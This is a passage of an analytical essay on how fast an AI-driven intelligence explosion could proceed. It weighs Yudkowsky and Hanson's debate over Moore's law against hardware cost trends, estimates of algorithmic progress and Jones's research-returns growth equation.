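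Sandberg describes two requirements that some growth theorists impose on models in advance. Knowledge must never become infinite in a finite time, and it must never have started from zero at a finite date in the past. When knowledge grows at a rate proportional to some power of itself, only exactly exponential growth meets both requirements. Sandberg objects that such a simple model need not hold for all time. Physicists use Newton's theory of gravity where it works, even though it also contains infinities.

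### Whether Moore's law would survive a change of researchers

Another way to get a bound is to extrapolate Moore's law without modeling its causes. A blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy takes Moore's law as the best historical analogy for the growth of machine intelligence. Computing power grew by about 60% a year for several decades, a roughly ten-billion-fold improvement, and human life did not fundamentally change. But people did the research throughout that period, so this history can't show what happens when the machines being improved also do the research.

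Yudkowsky once put this problem to Kurzweil, whose chart showed Moore's law continuing unchanged past the point where a $1,000 computer was a billion times as powerful as a human brain. Kurzweil replied on the spot that superintelligent machines would keep the trend going. He seemed to suggest that improving computers might become harder at the same rate as the machines became better at it. Yudkowsky saw no reason to expect the two rates to match. He thought the doubling time of Moore's law depends on the engineers, so faster engineers should shorten it.

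*Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky's post from the 2008 debate with Hanson, explains why historical data can't show whether Moore's law is exponential in calendar time or in the time that researchers spend thinking and experimenting. Human brains have always run at the same speed, so the two descriptions fit the past equally well. Their predictions differ only when the researchers speed up.

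Yudkowsky did not think that better office computers would speed up chip development much. He guessed that Intel's engineers would need 17 months instead of 18 for the next doubling if they had computers from ten years in the future, and 19 months if they had computers from ten years in the past. A reader objected that engineers need current computers to simulate new chips. Yudkowsky answered that a cluster of old machines could probably do the work at a small cost for Intel, though he admitted he had no inside knowledge.

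He contrasted this with an economy in which the researchers are software running on the chips they design, with robotic hands and sensors that speed up at the same rate. If their chips double in speed after 18 months and each later doubling takes half as long as the last, the formula gives infinite speed after 36 months. This assumes that the researchers get faster chips only at the end of each doubling. If they benefit from every improvement at once, the time falls to 26 months.

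*Sustained Strong Recursion* also considers what happens if the research gets stuck. If chip designers would need ten years to get past some obstacle, researchers running 64 times as fast would need about eight weeks. Yudkowsky stressed that none of this was a realistic forecast, and noted that slow hands and sensors could become the limit instead.

A more extreme case in Yudkowsky's 2013 paper makes the calendar version of Moore's law look very implausible. Minds running a million times as fast as ours would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds. If they still took 18 months to produce the next generation of computers, they would do 1.5 million years of thinking in that time. They might have to wait for factories and experiments, but then those delays would limit their progress, and a forecaster would have to estimate how long the delays last.

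Yudkowsky compares this to an argument the economist Robert Lucas made in 1976. Economists had observed a trade-off between inflation and unemployment while the US Federal Reserve was trying to restrain inflation. When the Federal Reserve tolerated more inflation to reduce unemployment, employers and workers came to expect higher prices, and the trade-off shifted. Lucas concluded that economists should model the causes of a pattern before predicting how a new policy will affect it. Moore's law could shift in the same way when machines do the research.

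Hanson defends reasoning from established patterns. In posts that Yudkowsky quotes, he argues that people who reason from the details of a case forget how quickly their errors accumulate, and that it is "way too easy" to invent new theories. He wants theorists to test their concepts on nearby cases, where data are plentiful, before applying them to distant ones. Psychological experiments give some support to relying on established patterns. People predict the date they will finish their Christmas shopping more accurately if they recall when they finished last year than if they imagine this year's shopping in detail.

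Hanson also objected to the model itself, calling it "extremely stark" in the comments on *Sustained Strong Recursion* and noting that it left out things that even the simplest standard growth models include. He added that several sources of growth can reinforce one another without growth speeding up. Yudkowsky agreed that feedback need not produce an explosion, since a process with low returns still grows slowly when its output feeds back into it.

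Yudkowsky replied to the broader argument by saying that a self-improving machine resembles its supposed precedents much less than this year's shopping resembles last year's. People also disagree about which precedents to use. Kurzweil chose Moore's law, and Hanson chose earlier transitions in economic growth, from which he predicted an economy that doubles every week to a month. Hanson's prediction therefore doesn't support a ceiling like Hall's, even though it relies on past patterns.

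Yudkowsky has the stronger argument about whether there is a maximum speed. Anyone who claims there is one has to show that Moore's law would keep the same pace in calendar time if the researchers changed, and the historical data are equally consistent with its pace changing too. But Hanson's caution that complicated models are hard to fit to limited data, which Yudkowsky concedes, applies to anyone who estimates the acceleration, including Solomonoff.

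Yudkowsky also overstates one of his arguments. He claims that any account in which research gets hard enough to prevent an explosion would wrongly imply that human engineers made less than exponential progress. That would follow if human effort had been constant, but he notes that Intel invested exponentially more researcher-hours. He adds that computing power doubled faster than the investment did, which suggests that rising effort explains only part of the trend. Intel may also have adjusted its spending to keep up with the progress the industry expected, in which case the smoothness of Moore's law reflects those adjustments as well as the difficulty of making chips.

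The two also disagreed about what the models should include. Hanson's typical example was a society of emulated human brains, which grows by making more copies. Yudkowsky thought that faster, larger and above all better-designed minds would matter far more than extra copies, just as no number of chimpanzees can do a human's intellectual work. Hanson replied to a draft of the paper that every model has to leave out important factors, and that he had not meant to call these negligible. Yudkowsky accepted the general point but thought the omissions made Hanson's estimates predictably too slow.

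In an afterthought to the 1985 paper, Solomonoff similarly suspected that a machine with n times the capacity of one scientist would do much more than n times the work, because its parts could share ideas far more fully than separate people can. He therefore thought he might have overestimated the machine capacity needed to match the whole community by a factor of 3 to 10 or more. He also thought he might have underestimated the cost of human-level hardware by a factor of 3 to 10, and expected the two errors to partly cancel. With costs halving every four years, a tenfold error in either estimate would move the model's starting date by about 13 years.

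## What the record of computer hardware shows

Solomonoff assumed that the cost of computing halves every four years, and Hall assumed about every 14 months. Each figure was roughly right for the decade before its author wrote but badly wrong for the decade after.

### Transistors, speed and price

Moore's law describes growth in the number of transistors, the tiny switches that make up a chip. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number on a given area of chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he revised the doubling time to two years. How much AI a fixed budget can run depends on price-performance, which is computing performance per dollar. Price-performance also depends on how fast the transistors work, how well a design uses them and what the manufacturer charges.

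For decades, smaller transistors used proportionally less power, so engineers could double the number on a chip without making it run hotter. This relationship, known as Dennard scaling, broke down around 2004. Clock speeds soon stalled, and manufacturers used the extra transistors to put several processing cores on each chip, which helps only with work that can run in parallel. Transistor counts kept growing but became a poorer guide to speed.

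### From clerks to microprocessors

In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, the economist Nordhaus (2007) compiled prices and speeds for 253 computing devices and methods, starting with pencil and paper. His unit is the computing power of a person who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies them in 80. He measured early machines by addition speed, later ones by formulas that also count memory and word length, and modern computers by standard test programs, then linked these measures into one index.

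Linking such different measures could have introduced a large error, so Nordhaus checked the result directly. A colleague ran a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications on an ordinary Dell computer. By that test, the computer was 470 billion times as powerful as a person, compared with 410 billion times by the index.

The price of a computation fell by a factor of about 7 trillion between 1850 and 2006, almost entirely after the Second World War. Nordhaus reports logarithmic rates, which convert to the following growth in computing power per dollar:

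| Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1850–1945 | under 1% | over a century |
| 1945–1955 | 57% | 18 months |
| 1955–1965 | 53% | 20 months |
| 1965–1975 | 44% | 23 months |
| 1975–1985 | 24% | 39 months |
| 1985–1995 | 110% | 11 months |
| 1995–2006 | 84% | 14 months |

Hall's rate matches the last row almost exactly. In 1985, Solomonoff chose a rate slightly below that of the slowest postwar decade, and the fastest decade followed. Nordhaus could not explain the slowdown of the 1960s and 1970s, even with decades of hindsight.

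The rates for 1985 to 2006 are also less certain than they appear in the table. Between 1992 and 2002, Nordhaus's index of computing power per dollar grew by 86% a year, but a test based on common office software showed growth of 68%. Over ten years, computing power per dollar would grow about 490-fold at the first rate and about 180-fold at the second.

Other researchers saw steady acceleration in the same history. Moravec (1998), in *Faster than exponential growth in computing power*, charted 150 computers and found that computing power per dollar at first rose a thousandfold every 20 years, and later every 10. Hall (2007) assumed the later rate.

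Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, tested statistically whether information technology has improved faster than exponentially. They used six measures, covering data storage, transmission and calculation and the cost of each, and kept only the record-setting machines. Five of the series go back to the nineteenth century. In all six the doubling time shrank, and a plain exponential fitted significantly worse than either a hyperbola or two exponentials joined at a break. They could not choose between these two or rule out Kurzweil's double exponential. The hyperbolas reach infinity at finite dates, but the margins of error are too wide for the dates to mean much.

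The three accelerating curves nearly match over the period with data but diverge widely after it, and none of them would have predicted how ordinary processors later developed.

### The slowdown after 2005

In *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (2023), Coyle and Hampton extended Nordhaus's approach to 2022. They matched processors' scores on industry-standard tests to their release prices and estimated separate trends for before 2005, 2005 to 2015, and after 2015. They also analysed graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many calculations in parallel and are widely used for AI. Their percentages are base-10 logarithms, so a stated 14% a year means multiplying by 1.39 each year.

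Epoch AI has newer figures for AI chips. For each quarter, it divides the total computing power of the chips sold by the inflation-adjusted spending on them.

| Hardware | Period | Yearly factor | Gain over ten years at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall's assumption | | 1.82 | 403 |
| Ordinary processors | 2005–2015 | 1.23 | 8 |
| Ordinary processors | 2015–2022 | 1.03 | 1.4 |
| GPUs | 2006–2015 | 1.39 | 27 |
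| GPUs | 2015–2022 | 1.21 | 6.5 |
| AI chips | 2023–2025 | 1.49 | 54 |

No data series since Hall's 2009 essay has matched the assumed growth rate of 1.8. Epoch AI's error range for AI chips, 1.36 to 1.66, is entirely below it. Price-performance also grew unevenly, rising only 6% a year until mid-2024 and then roughly doubling in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

The same is true over a period longer than three years. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's GB300, which went on sale in 2025, costs 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 and is about 200 times as powerful. Performance per dollar therefore rose by a factor of 37, or 49% a year over nine years. At Hall's rate, it would have risen by a factor of about 220.

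Hall's assumption looks better if AI needs less numerical precision than it used to. Epoch AI weights each operation by the number of bits it handles, so doing twice as many operations at half the precision doesn't count as an improvement. If developers moved from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers over those nine years without loss, the 37-fold gain would become 148-fold, or a factor of 1.74 a year. But part of that gain would be due to the programmers who made AI work with such coarse numbers.

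With a hardware factor of 1.49 and everything else in the Foresight Institute essay unchanged, the 30,000 AI researchers become about 650 million human equivalents after ten years, instead of 4.9 billion. The hardware record since 2009 suggests that Hall's ceiling was higher than necessary if the budget stays fixed.

### Better chips and bigger budgets

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the computing power used in the largest training runs has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020, while training costs have grown by a factor of 3.5 a year. More computing power per dollar accounts for the remaining factor of about 1.4, so on a logarithmic scale, more than three quarters of the growth came from higher spending.

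Spending growth like this has to stop fairly soon. A training run that costs $1 billion today would cost $525 billion in five years at the same rate. Chips could keep improving after spending levels off, and training compute would then grow by a factor of about 1.4 or 1.5 a year.

The world's total stock of AI computing power has also grown quickly, by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022 according to Epoch AI. Hall claimed the same rate as an upper bound on the yearly growth in AI labour, but reached it only by including software progress. Hardware alone has matched it because investors kept spending more. Hall's bound applies only to a fixed budget, so this growth doesn't refute it.

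The shares of growth in AI computing power that come from better chips and from higher spending change from year to year, so a forecast based on a single year can mislead. In Epoch AI's sales data, spending on AI chips roughly tripled in 2024, from $39 billion to $120 billion, while each dollar bought 23% more computing power than the year before. In 2025 spending rose 63%, to $196 billion, and each dollar bought 91% more computing power. Higher spending therefore accounted for most of the growth in 2024, while better chips accounted for more than half of it in 2025.

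Even if spending stopped growing, the stock of chips would keep growing quickly for a while. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025, so two thirds of the computing power at the end of the year had been added during it. If buyers had then spent the same amount in 2026 on chips that gave 49% more computing power per dollar, the stock would have doubled, ignoring chips that wore out. It would have grown by about 74% the next year, and growth would then have slowed gradually towards 49% a year.

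Price-performance also has some room to jump suddenly, because prices include the seller's profit. Google's TPU v6e delivers about 2.6 times as much computing power per dollar as the average AI chip sold in late 2025, largely because Google designs it and pays only the manufacturing cost, while Nvidia's customers pay a high margin. A developer that stopped paying such margins could get a large one-time increase in hardware per dollar within one purchasing cycle.

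Prices can also rise. Coyle and Hampton found that the cost of computing rose after 2015 on one of their four tests, which measures how fast a processor completes a single scientific computing task. They suggest that demand from AI and other heavy users contributed. Hall assumes that 30,000 AIs can keep renting servers at steadily falling prices, but if every company wanted AI researchers at once, rents would probably rise at first.

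### What each doubling cost in research

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, measured how much research went into Moore's law. They treated a technology's growth rate as the number of researchers multiplied by research productivity, which is the growth each researcher contributes. To estimate the number of researchers, they divided semiconductor firms' research spending by the wages of highly skilled workers, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired.

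Chip density kept doubling about every two years, but each doubling came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), a news report on an earlier draft, puts the decline in research productivity at 6.8% a year. Research effort had to grow at about that rate to keep density growing steadily, so it doubled roughly every ten years, a period in which density doubled five times.

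Moore's law therefore held steady only because research effort kept rising. If the number of researchers had stayed at its 1971 level, density would have grown about a thousandfold by 2014, instead of about three-millionfold. This estimate assumes that the difficulty of each improvement depends on the density already reached.

Measured research effort grew by a factor of about 1.07 a year, still far below the 3.3 needed for diminishing returns alone to justify Hall's ceiling. An AI workforce growing as fast as Hall supposed would more than offset diminishing returns of that size, and chip research would speed up unless something other than labour limited it.

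Spending on factories may also have driven Moore's law. Nagy and colleagues cite an estimate that the cost of a chip factory doubles every three years, or grows by about 26% a year. Bloom and colleagues' estimate covers research spending, so it leaves out most factory spending. If expensive factories contributed as much to Moore's law as clever designs did, adding AI researchers would help less than the figure of 1.07 suggests.

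Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* disputes that we should naturally expect each doubling to take the same effort, because one more doubling adds far more transistors to a chip that is already 32 million times as dense as its ancestor than it did to the ancestor. The objection is fair. Between 1971 and 2014 the number of transistors added per researcher rose more than 100,000-fold, so it seems odd to say that researchers became less productive. But Hall and Solomonoff both measure progress in doublings, and a later doubling took 18 times as many researchers, whether or not we call that a fall in productivity.

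### Chips already running and chips still to be built

A takeoff could use hardware that already exists. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, the world had the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s, Nvidia's leading AI chip of 2023, by January 2026. The largest data centre now has the equivalent of 1.5 million, and Epoch AI finds that the capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Nobody knows how many chips a human-level AI researcher would need. If each copy needed 50, the largest data centre could run 30,000 copies, the number Hall's thought experiment starts with, and 15 million chips could run 300,000.

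One developer's computing power could also grow much faster than the world's stock of chips. Epoch AI points out that the leading AI companies do not use most of the world's AI computing power. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025. A company with a tenth of the world's chips could in principle grow tenfold by renting the rest, without anyone building a factory. This might take weeks rather than years, though existing contracts and rising rents would make it harder, and the company could do it only once.

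Counting chips can also understate how much AI labour they support. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

New hardware takes much longer. A gigawatt data centre, which uses as much power as roughly a million American homes, takes about two years to build. Chip factories also take years to build, and new chips take years to design. Nvidia's Blackwell chips went on sale in late 2024 but did not account for most spending on AI chips until the second quarter of 2025.

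These delays don't set a strict maximum on growth over a few years, partly because suppliers plan ahead. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, published in 2025, examined bottlenecks in the chip supply chain and predicted that the stock of compute would grow by a factor of 2.25 a year up to December 2027. The stock tripled in 2025, so the bottlenecks did not hold growth to the predicted rate in the first year, though the forecast may still prove right on average.

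Over a few months, though, most of the new hardware has to come from factories and data centres that were already under construction when the takeoff began. The table shows how much hardware would be available after various periods, as a multiple of the starting amount, if three of the rates above continued:

| Time elapsed | Fixed budget, recent AI chips (1.49 a year) | Fixed budget, Hall's rate (1.82 a year) | Recent growth of world stock (3.3 a year) |
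|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.03 | 1.05 | 1.10 |
| 6 months | 1.22 | 1.35 | 1.82 |
| 1 year | 1.49 | 1.82 | 3.3 |
| 5 years | 7.3 | 20 | 390 |

In a takeoff that lasted a month, even the fastest of these rates would increase the amount of hardware by only a tenth. If AI labour grew a thousandfold in that month, almost all of the gain would have to come from reallocating existing chips and using them more efficiently. Slow chip production therefore limits how short a takeoff can be only if the takeoff needs much more hardware than already exists. The research organisation Forethought has modelled a software intelligence explosion, which needs no additional hardware.

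## What the record of algorithms shows

Better algorithms can make existing chips do more work as soon as programmers install them. Hall assumed that software improves as fast as hardware, by a factor of about 1.8 a year. Estimates for recent AI range from a factor of 1.09 to 60 a year, largely because researchers have measured different things.

### How to measure an algorithm's progress

Researchers choose a task and a score, then track how much computation it takes to reach that score as methods improve. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) does this for the accuracy of AlexNet, a 2012 neural network that recognised objects in photographs. By 2019, training a network to the same accuracy took one forty-fourth of the computation.

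A 44-fold gain over seven years is about five and a half doublings, or one every 15 months. That is growth by a factor of 1.72 a year. Chips that doubled in performance every two years would have improved only 11-fold in that time.

Hernandez and Brown also estimated that the effective compute of the largest AI experiments grew 7.5-million-fold between 2012 and 2018. Better algorithms, improving 1.72-fold a year, account for a factor of about 26, and more computing power accounts for the remaining factor of about 290,000.

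The result depends on the target score. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, studied the same kind of task and found that the computation needed halved every nine months, or fell by a factor of 2.5 a year, with a margin of error from four to 25 months. They point out that algorithms look less important when the target is low, because an old program can reach it with somewhat more computation. With a high target, the old program might need an impractically large amount, so almost all of the improvement seems to come from algorithms.

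### Rough parity with hardware

Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013) provides more evidence on Hall's "rough parity" between software and hardware. It covers logic problems, board games, factoring, physics simulation, operations research and machine learning. The data were noisy, but algorithms had contributed roughly 50% to 100% as much as hardware in these domains. In Hall's calculation, this would give software a logarithmic rate of 0.3 to 0.6 a year and the AI workforce an annual growth factor of 2.5 to 3.3. Hall used the top of that range, which is reasonable for an upper bound.

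Across computer science as a whole, algorithms have kept pace with hardware less often. In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) traced 113 families of algorithms, each made up of the known methods for solving one problem. About half had improved little or not at all, while 14% had improved enormously. On problems of moderate size, between 30% and 43% of the families had improved at least as much as hardware. An AI system that relied on many different algorithms might therefore be held back by the ones that don't improve, much as Hall expected the slowest component of a computer to hold back the rest.

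A better algorithm often helps more on bigger problems. A simple way to sort a list of n items takes about n² steps, and a good way takes about n log₂ n. The good method is about 100 times faster for a thousand items and about 50,000 times faster for a million. If someone's lists grew every year, the good method's advantage would grow too, even if nobody had improved the method.

Software progress may also depend on changes in hardware. Erdil and Besiroglu note that some new algorithms are better on any machine, while others adapt programs to new machines, for example by splitting the work into pieces that a modern chip can process in parallel. If hardware stopped changing, programmers would eventually run out of adaptations to make.

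Even a long, steady record can be a poor guide to the next few years. In Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky's online discussion of AI forecasts, the AI researcher Paul Christiano cites Grace's finding that programs for the board game Go improved by about one stone (a unit of handicap) a year. This pace lasted from 1980 to 2015. Google DeepMind's best program then reached a level about 3,200 Elo points above the best program of 2012. That gain took five years, but would have taken 16 at the earlier rate of 200 points a year. After allowing for extra hardware and for a testing method that exaggerates large differences, Christiano guesses that Go programs were about ten years ahead of the old trend.

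Christiano thinks Go programs improved suddenly because few people had invested much in them before. He expects such jumps to become rarer as a technology grows into a large industry, as AI has. This makes a sudden jump less likely in AI research than it was in Go, but a steady average rate of past progress still doesn't set a maximum for future progress.

### Training language models

In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) statistically analyzed 231 models from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that the computation needed to train a language model to a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a margin of error from 4.5 to 14.3 months. This implies that efficiency grew by a factor of 2.7 a year (between 1.8 and 6.3), or roughly 22,000-fold over about ten years. They attributed a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of progress, to the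 transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models. They added that this could be too low if transformers also made it easier to use large amounts of computing power.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the source of the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They trained small transformers, removed one improvement at a time and measured how much more computation each network needed. They also compared the transformers with an LSTM, the design that transformers replaced. The modern transformer was only 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM, although multiplying the separate gains predicts a factor of 21.7. Including other researchers' estimates for improvements not covered by the experiments brought the total to 76.

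They then trained networks of different sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grows with scale, like that of the good sorting method. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extrapolating this trend to 2023 computing budgets gives an advantage of 352 times. Developers gained another factor of 3.7 by balancing model size and training data better, which also matters more at large scale. Everything else contributed a factor of 2.6. Multiplied together, these gains come to a factor of about 3,360, or 2.1 per year.

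The 352 figure is an extrapolation from very small networks, the largest of which had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). A slight error in the measured trend would change the result a great deal. The team also acknowledges that people have put less effort into optimizing large LSTMs than into optimizing large transformers. But the team directly observed some dependence on scale in the experiments, and this affects what the historical rate means.

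In a software intelligence explosion, developers could enlarge their training runs only by taking chips from other work, so they would get few of the gains that came from applying the same designs at ever larger scale. The gains that don't depend on scale, a factor of 2.6 over 11 years, average only 9% a year. AI researchers might invent another design as important as the transformer, which could bring a large gain at once on existing chips. But its benefits might not show up in small experiments.

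Gundlach and colleagues also show that the measured rate depends on which old program serves as the baseline. For example, developers might train ever larger transformers using mixture of experts, a known technique that activates only part of the network for each input. Their algorithms would appear to improve by about 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, but would stay twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer the whole time.

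The 9% figure probably underestimates overall software progress because it leaves out better training data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that better data may account for most of what researchers have called algorithmic progress. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) compared older and newer model designs and training texts. They found that the data had contributed more than the designs, though they consider it naive to conclude that work on designs hardly mattered. The older text collection, from 2019, held only about 9 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), taken from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. By 2025, researchers were collecting text from the whole internet and training a separate program to predict which pages would improve a model. AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips could keep improving data, although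 the filtering and testing would use some of those chips.

Newer models seem to have improved faster. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests to put the models on one scale, even if they never took the same test. It gave each model a capability number and each test a difficulty number, and assumed that scores follow an S-shaped curve as capability rises relative to difficulty. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score about 50%, and a much more capable model should score close to 100%. The paper then compared capability with training computation to estimate how much of the improvement came from software. According to Epoch AI's summary, the training computation needed to reach the same capability falls about sixfold each year.

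A single capability number hides differences between skills. Anthropic's Claude models scored higher than the method predicted on a programming test and lower on one that involves images. The sixfold rate also covers reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, while the studies that end in 2023 do not. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the switch to reasoning improved models as much as a tenfold increase in training computation would have. But reasoning models cost much more to run, so the switch makes training more efficient and use less efficient.

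Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities. Published rates of software progress don't all support this. Training computation has grown fivefold a year, so a sixfold annual gain from software would account for 53% of the growth in effective compute, measured in doublings, but a 2.1-fold gain would account for only 32%. Kaplan adds that public estimates of the computation used to train Claude models have typically been too high. If so, analysts who rely on them understate the contribution of algorithms relative to computing power.

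### Running a model

Hall's thought experiment depends on how many AI researchers a fixed income can pay for, so the cost of running a model matters more than the cost of training one. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. That cost fell by 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a 75% score on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, cost 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

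The cost of that exam result fell 725-fold, or about 80-fold a year, far above the average. Costs fall fastest when a level of performance is new, by 75-fold a year, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies briefly charge a premium for a new ability, until competitors catch up.

Prices can fall without any change in algorithms. Cheaper chips explain a factor of about 1.5 a year, which leaves a factor of 8.7 for everything else, including changes in profit margins. A reader of the article objected that investors are covering AI companies' losses and so subsidising the companies' customers. A constant percentage subsidy would make AI look cheaper without changing the rate at which its price falls, but a growing subsidy would exaggerate that rate.

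Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, tried to separate algorithms from these other causes. They used the prices of models that anyone can download, because many companies compete to run them and profit margins should be thin. They then removed the effect of cheaper hardware. For a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, the remaining gain was 3.2-fold a year, with a margin of error from 1.5 to 6.8. The estimate comes from a small number of models over about a year and a half. Results also vary between tests of similar skills. *The Price of Progress* cites another study in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and 3.2-fold on another.

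Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, collected 21,024 posted prices from 86 companies and found much slower declines. The price of using the same model fell by about 10% a year. Adjusted for the quality of the models on sale, prices fell by 52% a year, so a dollar bought 2.1 times as much as it had the year before. Roodman and Bye track the cheapest model that reaches a given score, while Zhu's index tracks the whole market, including customers who stay with expensive models. A company running its own AI researchers would presumably switch to the cheapest suitable model.

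However, the price of a completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models use so many more tokens that the increase cancelled out the drop in price per token. Customers may get better work for the same price.

Zhu also checked whether the result depended on tests whose questions may have leaked into the models' training data. Excluding those tests hardly changed the models' ranking but changed the estimated yearly rate of price decline by a factor of 1.6. So researchers who agree on which models are better can still disagree about how fast prices are falling.

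### Catching up with a stronger model

The highest estimates come from measuring how quickly later models catch up with earlier ones. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that the training computation needed to match an existing capability falls between 16-fold and 60-fold each year. A commenter objected that the result depends heavily on a few models, such as Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers used a lot of computing power to make up for inefficient algorithms, so almost any later model looks efficient by comparison.

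Later models can also learn from the answers of stronger ones. Suppose a developer spends $100 million training a powerful model and then $1 million training a small model to imitate it, and the small model does nearly as well. Training costs for that level of ability would appear to have fallen a hundredfold, even though the developer could not have made the small model for $1 million without the powerful one.

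This kind of progress would not help build the first AI that matches a human researcher, because that AI would have no stronger AI to learn from. But the progress could make a large difference soon afterwards. If the first such system were expensive to run, its developer could train a cheaper model to imitate it and run many more copies on the same chips.

### Hall's calculation with current rates

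If the 30,000 researchers resign again, but hardware improves by a factor of 1.49 a year, as recent AI chips have, the result now depends mostly on which estimate of software progress we use. Tadepalli (2026) gives another estimate in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pooling the running-cost estimate of 3.2 with three training estimates to get 2.5 a year, with a range from 1.5 to 7.5.

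| Software estimate | Software factor per year | Hardware and software together | Human equivalents after 1 year | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall's original rates | 1.82 | 3.3 | 100,000 | 12 million |
| Training, gains that don't depend on scale | 1.09 | 1.6 | 49,000 | 340,000 |
| Training, all gains from 2012 to 2023 | 2.1 | 3.1 | 94,000 | 9 million |
| Tadepalli's pooled estimate | 2.5 | 3.7 | 112,000 | 22 million |
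| Running cost, without hardware gains | 3.2 | 4.8 | 144,000 | 76 million |
| Training, combined tests | 6 | 8.9 | 268,000 | 1.7 billion |

Hall's hardware rate was too high, and most of these estimates suggest that the software rate was too low. If software improves by a factor of 2.1 a year, the two errors almost cancel, and the total is slightly below Hall's ceiling of 3.3. With the estimate based on running costs, which best matches Hall's question, the total is 4.8. The margin of error on that estimate allows a total anywhere from 2.3 to 10, so it is unclear whether a fixed budget has already gained capacity faster than Hall's ceiling. Roodman and Bye's 13-fold fall in price, which already includes hardware, is well above the ceiling.

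Measured by test scores, what a fixed income can buy has therefore improved faster than Hall's ceiling would allow. Hall used 2009 rates of improvement, and the calculation did not rule out faster software progress after deep learning arrived. The faster progress did not require AIs to take over the research, since people did nearly all of it during the period covered by the estimates that end in 2023.

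The number of human-equivalent researchers per dollar may not have grown this fast. The model that scored 75% on GPQA Diamond in January 2025 could not do a scientist's job, and neither could 725 copies of it. Tadepalli similarly criticises standard economic models of research for implying that enough first-year computer science students could outperform Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In Tadepalli's own model, lower running costs add labour only for tasks that AI can already do.

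Once an AI could do a researcher's whole job, a lower running cost would mean more AI researchers for the same budget. But that cost would have to include failed attempts, checking and all the tokens used, and Zhu's price per completed task suggests that this total can stay flat even while the price of reaching a given test score falls. The early drop in price might also help the AI's developer less than its customers. If part of the 75-fold yearly fall comes from a shrinking profit margin, a developer running its own model gains nothing from that part, because it never paid the margin.

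One recent measurement comes closer to counting workers. Epoch AI's figures on the world's capacity to run AI agents imply that each unit of computing power could run about 1.8 times as many agents as a year earlier, which happens to match Hall's software rate. Since chips also improve by a factor of 1.49 a year, a fixed budget could run 2.6 times as many agents each year, which is below the ceiling. But agents are not necessarily researchers, and counting them doesn't measure how much better each one has become.

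Measurements at a fixed score also leave out new abilities, which Hernandez and Brown thought were probably a larger part of AI progress than efficiency gains. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives the example of long texts. The original transformer could in principle read a text of any length, but beyond a fairly short one it needed so much memory that the chips did almost no useful work. A technique from 2019 made longer texts practical but lowered quality somewhat, and later techniques recovered most of the loss. On a test of short questions, the 2019 technique would have looked like a step backwards.

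## Returns to research and the condition for acceleration

Better software lets a fixed stock of chips run more AI researchers, but those researchers have harder problems left to solve. Progress speeds up if the extra researchers more than make up for the extra difficulty. Economists compare the two effects with a standard equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995. It can explain why economic growth stayed roughly constant over the twentieth century while the number of researchers grew exponentially.

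### Jones's equation

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of a technology, L is the amount of research labour and δ is a constant. For AI software, A is algorithmic efficiency.

The exponent λ describes how the pace of progress changes when more researchers work at the same time. If λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace. If they duplicate one another's work, λ is below 1. At λ = 0.5, for example, it takes four times as many researchers to double the pace.

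The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing the equation by A gives a growth rate of δL^λ A^(−β). If β = 0, a team of fixed size improves the technology at a constant percentage rate. If β = 1, the rate at which the same team improves the technology halves every time A doubles.

Economists call models built on this equation semi-endogenous. Growth comes from research inside the economy, but when β is positive, steady growth requires a growing research workforce, and workforce growth is set outside the model.

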